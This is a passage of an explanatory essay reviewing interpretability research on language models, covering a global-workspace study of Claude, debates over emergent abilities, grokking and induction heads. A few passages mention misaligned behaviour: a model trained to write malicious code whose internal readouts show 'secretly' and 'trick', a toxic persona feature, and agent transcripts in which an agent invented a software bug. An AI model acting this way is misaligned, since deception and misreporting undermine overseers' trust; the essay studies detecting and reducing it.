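Like the direction for honesty, the toxic persona feature can be used to control behaviour, though this doesn't reveal a circuit. People chose the word "persona" after reading the passages on which the feature was most active, but a feature that represents wrongdoing in general might be active on much the same passages.

More recent work adds some support for the idea that models represent who is speaking. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method for listing the words that a model's internal activity disposes it to use. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lists for ordinary prompts included "secretly" and "trick". When a normally trained Claude model played a character other than Claude, "fictional" appeared. Neel Nanda was not very impressed by the first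 result. He suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy to detect anyway, and notes that narrow training may keep the training topic active in a model all the time. If so, such words may reflect what the model was recently trained on more than which character it represents as speaking.

### A workspace inside Claude

Gurnee and colleagues also make the much larger claim that language models have something like a global workspace. The term comes from Bernard Baars's theory that the human brain contains many specialised processors that work separately and without awareness. In his account, information becomes consciously accessible, so that a person can talk about it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small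 example on an open model, says the work doesn't settle the question.

According to the theory, a workspace should have five functional properties. Information in it should be reportable, controllable on instruction, used in silent reasoning, and available to many different operations, and routine processing should not need it. The researchers searched for internal states using only the first property, reportability, and then tested whether those states had the other four.

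Their search tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates what the model would be more likely to say if its activity changed slightly. For layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at position t in that layer and h(final, t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 prompts, so that the result would reflect a general disposition and not the needs of one context. Combining this with the step that turns the final vector into word scores gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. Combinations of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, make up what they call the J-space. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

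In a swap, the researchers measure how strongly two of these directions are present, exchange the two values, and leave everything else unchanged. If "spider" is at 5 and "ant" is at 1, they set "spider" to 1 and "ant" to 5. The table lists their main tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" before it answers | Across 14 categories, the new word reached the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
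| Control | Tell the model to think about something while it copies an unrelated sentence | The concept appeared in a substantial share of trials, and almost never without the instruction |
| Reasoning | Swap an unspoken intermediate step | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
| Many uses | Make the same swap, such as France for China, under different questions | 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
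| Not needed for routine work | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage | Answers about the language changed, but the model went on writing Spanish |

The result in the first row is almost guaranteed, because the method looks for directions that make the model say things. The reasoning test is more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in its middle layers although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the internal representation of "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6.

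Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the direction for "spider" does not already include some "8". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The researchers also derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

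In contrast to the case of 36 + 59, the textbook order of steps matched what happened inside Claude Opus 4.5 when it silently worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the readouts in that order, at successively later layers. A model may well follow the textbook order of operations while carrying out each operation in its own way.

The claim about routine work is harder to assess. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, the model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step factual questions fell almost to zero. The model depended much less on the J-space when it wrote out its working for school maths problems, as expected if the written steps can hold information that the workspace would otherwise have to hold. Factual recall survived in multiple-choice tests but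 suffered in TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could *define* automatic processing in a model as processing that doesn't need the J-space, but then the prediction that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition and experiments couldn't test it.

Neuroscientists who read drafts of the paper suggested some of the tests. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of comments Anthropic invited from outside experts, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache objected that the first draft didn't show ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing way in which a stimulus enters the human workspace. They proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the model's activity followed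 the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through its layers, where the other measures had placed the start of the workspace, the activity settled on one country or the other.

The theory made a prediction that could have failed, and the prediction held. The evidence would be stronger if no other account predicted the same thing, but Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers for reasons unconnected with workspaces.

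Another test was based on an experiment in which people have to avoid an obvious answer. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and then had to name either the country described or a different one. After "France" was removed from the early workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked for the country, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. This result doesn't follow from the claim that a model represents the topic of what it reads.

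### What critics dispute

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop modern workspace theory, are largely persuaded, but they stress that transformers lack the looping signals that sustain the workspace's contents in the brain. A transformer's layers run in one direction only, although the text it writes does feed back into it. They also point out that people share the limit on self-report shown by Lindsey and colleagues' addition experiment, since people will sincerely explain choices they never made.

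Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, in the same collection, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are accessible for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream also connects separate specialised modules, as in the original theory. They think the evidence is strong for the weakest claim and suggestive for a single stream. They observe that the lens selects directions that affect what a model says, so it isn't surprising if those directions also have wide effects inside the model. The directions that matter for arithmetic may work through quite separate mechanisms from those that matter for poetry. No one has yet explained how information gets into the J-space.

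The dispute is over how much mechanism the word "workspace" implies. The five properties are functional, and a collection of unrelated mechanisms could have all of them. Gurnee and colleagues also offer structural evidence, such as a small set of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. When these heads were disabled, the rate at which the model reported a concept researchers had planted in it fell from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because the heads were picked out using average scores, and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

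In the remaining comment, Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results but leaves others to judge whether it resembles a global workspace. His team tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They had weak success changing what the model reported, and the translation tests worked well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is less capable.

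On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer in Qwen worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda describes how this could happen without two-step reasoning. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general representation of Frenchness with the concept of a capital city and produce "Paris" without first identifying "France". He doubts that Claude does this, because the two kinds of swap differ in depth, but thinks his questions for Qwen may have been too easy to rule it out in that model.

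Nanda raises a similar worry about language. Anthropic had earlier found that asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages activated the same core features, which suggests that it represents the concept first and then translates it. The swap experiments seemed to confirm this, because exchanging the English directions for "big" and "long" changed the model's Chinese answer from the word for "big" to the word for "long". Nanda points out that the directions for a word in two languages may be similar, in which case changing one partly changes the other.

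Gurnee and colleagues also derived a training method from their account. If silent reasoning uses representations of what a model might say, then teaching a model what to say when it is interrupted and asked to reflect should also change its behaviour when nobody interrupts. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on such reflections. On transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and suppressing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. Nanda admires the technique but thinks several other theories could have inspired it. The suppression result supports the workspace account more specifically than the improvement does.

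### Which accounts took risks

A prediction is risky if it could easily have failed and rival accounts don't make it. The proposal about gradient descent made a risky prediction about the order of examples, and tests from outside the model were enough to show that it failed, at least for pretrained models. Wurgaft and colleagues' account correctly predicted how the time before memorising would grow, although nobody had traced a circuit for it. The persona account is a less clear case, because the control with the security class helped to suggest the explanation that it now supports. The account's riskier predictions were about other kinds of bad advice and a shared internal cause.

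The workspace theory also made predictions that could have failed, but prompts alone could not have tested most of them. When a model copies a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, its output contains only the sentence, so researchers have to look inside the model to see the 9 and then the 7. But as Nanda says, the lens mostly shows which quantities a model is using, not how it computes them, so the workspace account still lacks many of the parts and connections a mechanist would want.

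Holtzman and Tan complain that prompting has revealed abilities nobody knew to look for, while interpretability has mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. This is true of the persona features and much of the workspace research, though the workspace hypotheses came from neuroscience rather than prompting. Addition is an exception. The carrying account could have been used to make risky predictions, but its only support was the model's own explanation, and asking the model again would probably have produced the same answer.

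## Do abilities appear suddenly as models get larger?

Addition is also the best-known example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly as language models get larger. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that the largest version was far better at arithmetic than the next largest. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlighted the results for adding three-digit numbers. Models with up to about 6 billion parameters got no more than about 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%.

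This was surprising because language models improve very predictably overall. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. As models get larger and train on more text, their loss falls along a smooth curve. Ganguli and colleagues compared single abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a season's average.

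In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one test, models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that its design caused this. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

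Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always requires a model of a particular size. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and another model, both more than twice as large, did not. The researchers thought better training data might be one reason.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, and that an answer counts as correct only if all k of its tokens are right. Then

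loss = (N/c)^α, p = e^(−loss), score ≈ p^k,

where c is a positive constant, α is a negative one, and p is the chance of getting a single token right. The table shows what happens when an answer has ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A model that gets half its tokens right has already learned a good deal, but it gives a perfect answer only about once in a thousand attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, yet it adds more to the exact-match score.

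The formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, but the approximation still gives curves of the right shape. If we apply it roughly to GPT-3's three-digit sums and assume each answer required three correct digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit would then have risen by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. So the improvement would have slowed where the exact-match score seems to jump. This is only an illustration, since some of the answers have four digits and GPT-3 may not process digits one at a time.

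Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. Suppose a question has two options and a model raises the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51. Its mark goes from zero to one, although the model has hardly changed. A measure called the Brier score uses the probabilities themselves, and the squared difference between the probability of the right option and 1 would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24.

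Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument by having versions of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. On longer answers, exact-match scores rose sharply with model size, but the number of tokens that needed correcting fell smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, answered correctly more often than chance.

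They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of sudden improvement, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice marks, accounted for over 92% of the cases that Wei had identified by hand. This count would be weaker evidence if most of the tests used those two metrics anyway. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice marks had risen suddenly, its Brier scores improved smoothly.

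Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. Small networks that compress pictures and then reconstruct them improved steadily with size, but they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when an answer counted as correct only if they got several characters right in a row.

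These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump, and that it did so in some well-known cases. They don't show that scoring produces every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. Some readers missed this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the earlier work had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

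### Whether the smoother score is the right one

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because it doesn't show why the intermediate steps of a calculation improve, and because some jumps occurred on tasks where the model only has to classify something.

Jason Wei later argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. When someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep using exact match, but it doesn't conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of why exact-match scores jump, because a model can improve steadily before its answers are exactly right.

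Wei's point about prediction is stronger. He argued that a smoother metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict from small models when a larger one would start answering correctly, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also showed that performance on some tasks jumps even under smoother metrics. When models had to convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even their loss on the answers improved abruptly at a certain size, and on another task several partial-credit metrics rose sharply at the same point.

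CSET observes that researchers found the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. For some abilities, it is hard to know in advance what to measure. CSET's example is a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, so that experts could judge whether the model helped. Such a task has no obvious equivalent of counting wrong digits.

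*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that test scores are harder to predict than loss but often follow simple curves under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks, and concludes that careful metrics reduce this irregularity but don't eliminate it.

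An ability can also be out of reach for a small model no matter how it is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. This is a counterexample to the claim that abilities only ever seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored, though Schaeffer and colleagues didn't make that claim.

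### Loss instead of size

A model's size is a poor guide to how much it has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of good text can beat a larger one trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by their loss on the training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 sets of questions at many points during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

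Scores on eight of the sets improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the models split it into tokens, so it isn't a general threshold.

Du and colleagues found the same threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability of the right option instead of counting right answers. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they point out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has become better at the task. For example, on questions with four options, a model that always gives a random option a probability of 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option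 a probability of 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right answer. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement might have come from learning to be less confident.

Other work supports using loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that small transformers of different sizes began to recall earlier sequences at about the same loss, with one partial exception, though the larger ones reached it with fewer training examples. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a general pattern in which models that predict text equally well have the same capabilities.

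If so, much of the apparent effect of size comes from how well the model predicts text. This better explains when abilities appear, but it doesn't identify what a model learns as its loss passes 2.2.

### Two clusters of results

All of these comparisons are also weakened because researchers usually train only one model of each size. A number called a seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their seed and found that the models' results often fell into two separate clusters.

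In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size, each with a different random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well on the longer sums and others nearly always failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually as the models got larger.

A simplified example shows how this can look like a jump. Suppose that every successful model scores 90% and every unsuccessful one scores 5%.

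| Proportion of models that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 55% | 52% | 90% |
| 70% | 64.5% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with size, although no model scores near it. The most common score jumps from 5% to 90% once more than half of the models succeed. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may see the score jump at any of these steps, or even fall.

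The results still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured each model's loss on the token it predicted worst in each answer. This loss changes continuously but is low only if the model predicts every token well, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. However, the best results improved suddenly with size. No model succeeded below a certain size, but some did very well as soon as models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Most models of that size still failed, so someone who trained only one would probably have concluded that the ability needed a larger network.

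Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive for Zhao and colleagues, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of the top of each network with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the text came from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10% their scores split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored about as well as guessing or better. The larger models all reached that level at 10%. The models in the lower cluster failed to answer in the required format, so this experiment is better evidence about how models learn to take a multiple-choice test than about how they acquire knowledge.

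Its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that loss determines ability. The models' loss on their training text varied smoothly around a single typical value, but their MMLU results fell into clusters. Perhaps loss predicts an ability well once a model is far past the point where the ability appears, but poorly near that point. Rebuilding part of a trained model may also add variation that ordinary training doesn't produce.

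In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and another that moves the first auxiliary. For instance, "The dog that can bark will sleep" should become "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", but moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" On sentences where the rules give different answers, most models with six layers scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, as if they had learned neither rule consistently. Here the rule a model follows explains its score without reference to any of the model's components.

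### Why the tokens improve

GPT-3's exact-match scores jumped while its accuracy on single tokens rose steadily because the exact-match score multiplies the chances of getting each token right. This metric argument doesn't mention a circuit, and finding the attention heads that do the addition wouldn't improve the explanation. The same reasoning applies to image networks with quite different designs, which supports the view that an explanation can be complete without describing the network's parts.

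But the argument doesn't explain why accuracy on single tokens rises. It would work equally well whether the models had memorised more sums or learned a better procedure for adding. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' account explains how a gradually rising chance of success can produce a jump, but not why larger models are more likely to succeed. A mechanist can reasonably say that, for anyone who wants to understand addition, explaining these improvements is more important than explaining the jump.

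Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, explain mechanistically how some simpler abilities appear. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models of each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, so more of them had learned it by the end of training.

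In these models, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues recorded where the attention heads attended just after the jump, and made up to 16 heads in the earlier version attend to the same places. This recovered most of the improvement. One of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the pair that completes "Mr Dursley".

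This explains why accuracy on a single token improved, which the metric argument isn't meant to explain. The experiment also suggests why size matters. In artificial tasks where the researchers knew which positions a model should attend to, models with more attention heads learned more efficiently, and a model pushed towards the right positions learned almost at once. It is less clear how far this applies to large models or to harder abilities, such as arithmetic.

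The jumps in Pythia may be compatible with the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt at a time. If a model learns to handle each prompt abruptly, but different prompts at different times, its average score over thousands of prompts can still rise smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Eric Michaud and others that networks learn language in many separate pieces, and that larger networks learn more of them. If that is right, GPT-3's smooth improvement might consist of many small jumps, which a score averaged over arithmetic problems would not show.

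### Emergence without a jump

Many people in this debate assume that an ability has to appear suddenly to count as emergent. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts if it jumps on an all-or-nothing metric but improves continuously on a finer one. According to Krakauer and colleagues, suddenness is the wrong test, because the shorter description they require for emergence can become possible gradually. A rapid change may be a sign of emergence, but only if it makes such a description possible.

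The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds don't address what makes an ability emergent. He considers an ability such as recognising cats emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and arises from the way many simple neurons work together. By this definition, emergence is very common. CSET remarks that it is hard to think of a system without emergence in the broad sense used in the study of complex systems. Krakauer and colleagues also require a short description of the system, which a network may lack even if it depends on millions of neurons working together.

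By their standard, the shape of GPT-3's curve can't show whether its ability to add is emergent. If a model gradually replaced thousands of memorised sums with a general procedure, its ability to add would be a good candidate for emergence, even if its scores never jumped. A rise from 8% to 80% would not be a good candidate if it came from memorising more sums.

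## Do abilities appear suddenly during training?

The jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic appeared when researchers compared finished models of different sizes. A single network's scores can also jump during training. Researchers can study these jumps more closely because they can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, as often as they like and examine each one.

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described a sudden improvement, which they called grokking, in small transformers trained on mathematical operations. The networks soon got all their training examples right but did badly on examples they hadn't seen. Much later, when further training seemed pointless, they abruptly began to get the unseen examples right too.

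### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. It quickly learned the pairs in its training set, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues looked for a progress measure, a quantity that changes steadily while the headline score stays flat. They already knew that the finished network adds by combining waves at five frequencies, so they could check how far each earlier checkpoint relied on those waves. One can write a network's scores for all the pairs as a sum of waves, much as one can split a sound into pure tones. They defined two measures:

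- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the waves that the adding circuit uses remain in the scores, along with a constant. It is low if the circuit is good enough by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing from the scores and everything else remains. It is low if the network can get those pairs right from memory. Memorised answers don't follow a few neat waves, so losing five frequencies hardly affects them.

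These measures divided training into three phases.

1. **Memorisation**, up to about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss both fall, while restricted loss stays high. The network is learning its training pairs by heart.
2. **Circuit formation**, from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises. The network still gets the training pairs right, but it relies more and more on the circuit. Training loss and test loss (the loss on unseen pairs) both stay flat.
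3. **Cleanup**, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Restricted loss continues to fall, and test loss drops suddenly.

Training included weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero. Once the circuit can solve the training pairs, the memorised answers are redundant, and weight decay removes them. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's study of rearrangements, found the same three phases. It explains that test results improve so late because the network must both learn a general solution and get rid of the memorised one. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that, on an unseen pair, the circuit gives the right answer a positive score, leftover memorisation gives one wrong answer a high score, and the other 111 answers score zero.

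| Stage | Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early circuit formation | 1 | 20 | 3.74 | 19.0 |
| Middle | 3 | 20 | 1.88 | 17.0 |
| End of circuit formation | 5 | 20 | 0.56 | 15.0 |
| After cleanup | 8 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

During circuit formation, restricted loss falls by 85% but test loss falls by only about a fifth, and the network still outputs the wrong answer. Then the answer and the test loss both change quickly.

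All-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain grokking, because test loss, a continuous measure, also stays nearly flat and then drops. Some changes inside the network are sharp too. The sum of the squared weights falls fastest during cleanup, when the network's waves also become concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual, not sudden. This describes the circuit's growth well, but the removal of the memorised answers less well.

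### The formation of induction heads

Induction heads, which complete "Mr Dursley" by matching and copying, form much more abruptly. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached 0.4 by about 5 billion and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th.

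Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. Training loss is averaged over so many tokens that learning to add would not visibly change it, so a visible bump implies a widespread change. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, one model became much better during the window at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which the text repeats. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so a model that matches earlier text and copies what came next would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

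Finer measures don't remove this jump. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) compares four measures on repeated random tokens. Two are accuracy, which doesn't change as the right token rises from last place among 50,257 candidates to second, and the token's average rank, which reflects that whole rise. The other two measure individual heads. Accuracy rose slightly later than the rest, but all four changed abruptly at around the same time. The change was less steep when fewer stretches of training text contained repeated token pairs, so abruptness is a matter of degree.

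Olsson and colleagues also altered some models so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which does the job of the previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally learn little from context, then showed the same sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. Apparently the need to link two layers had prevented or delayed this improvement. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that something else may develop at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models.

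### Three parts that need each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked why the change is sudden. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The network had to give the label that had followed the matching character. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so it couldn't memorise them. At first it learned only to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave it 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

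The researchers then repeated the training but held parts of the calculation at their correct values from the start, so the network had to learn only the rest. They call this technique clamping.

| Parts supplied by the researchers | Parts the network had to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
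| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Each part is learned fairly smoothly when the others are already in place, and the sudden change appears when the network has to learn several at once. Singh and colleagues explain this with a model in which performance depends on a product. In its simplest form, three numbers a, b and c have to multiply to 1, and the loss is

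½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) · bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, so a grows about 90 times as fast. When all three start small, they grow very slowly at first. As they get larger, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss drops.

The exact-match scores discussed in connection with GPT-3 also multiply several numbers together, but that multiplication comes from how answers are marked. In the induction circuit, it comes from how the parts work together. Whichever score is used, finding the right label is useless if the network can't copy it, and copying is of little use until the network can find the right label.

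The three parts develop together, and they don't have to form in a fixed order for the head to appear. Different kinds of data can delay different parts. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of characters, matching took longer to learn. When they used more labels, copying took longer, although earlier researchers had often assumed that copying was easy. Someone who tracked only when the whole circuit formed would have seen a similar delay in both cases.

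Other studies support the idea that a sudden change doesn't need a sudden cause. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the training of a small transformer using 19 quantities. Three of them together form an induction head, and the loss dropped in almost the same way when only those three could change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples in the crucial window. The paper proposes that small contributions accumulate until they pass a threshold.

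The circuit also keeps changing after the ability appears. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia 1B could match and copy after about 6 billion tokens of training and OLMo 1B after about 10 billion, but the heads responsible changed substantially during the rest of training. Some of the dominant heads stopped behaving like induction heads altogether. "Find an earlier match, copy what followed" still described what the models could do, while a diagram naming particular heads would have become outdated. This favours the functional description as an account of the ability over time, though an engineer who wanted to disable the ability at a given checkpoint would still need to know which heads were responsible then.

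### Smooth curves made of small jumps

In grokking, a steady process produces a sudden change in the score, but a score can also improve smoothly while the network learns in sudden steps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out what would follow if networks learn in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a network either has it or doesn't. They assume that networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first.

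Suppose that the kth quantum helps with a proportion of predictions that is proportional to k^−(α+1), and that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps. After a network has learned the first n, the loss that it could still remove by learning the rest is roughly proportional to

n^−α.

If α is 1, doubling the number of quanta roughly halves the remaining loss. The model learns each quantum all at once, but there are so many quanta, and most reduce the loss so little, that the total loss follows a smooth curve. Researchers find the same kind of curve when they plot language models' loss against size.

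Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure, made up of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. A separate code indicated which subtask to do. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. The average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts.

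The researchers had built these data from separate pieces, so the experiment shows only that a smooth curve *can* be made of jumps. The evidence from language is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it dropped at several. They suggest that predicting such a token depends on several quanta, much as some traits depend on several genes. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can explain almost any gradual improvement by assuming enough quanta.

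Rival theories predict similar curves, so the shape of the average curve alone can't show whether individual subtasks are learned suddenly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also divides learning into separate subtasks, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also treats skills as separate, but reports that Michaud and colleagues' model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

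### Breakthroughs that the average hides

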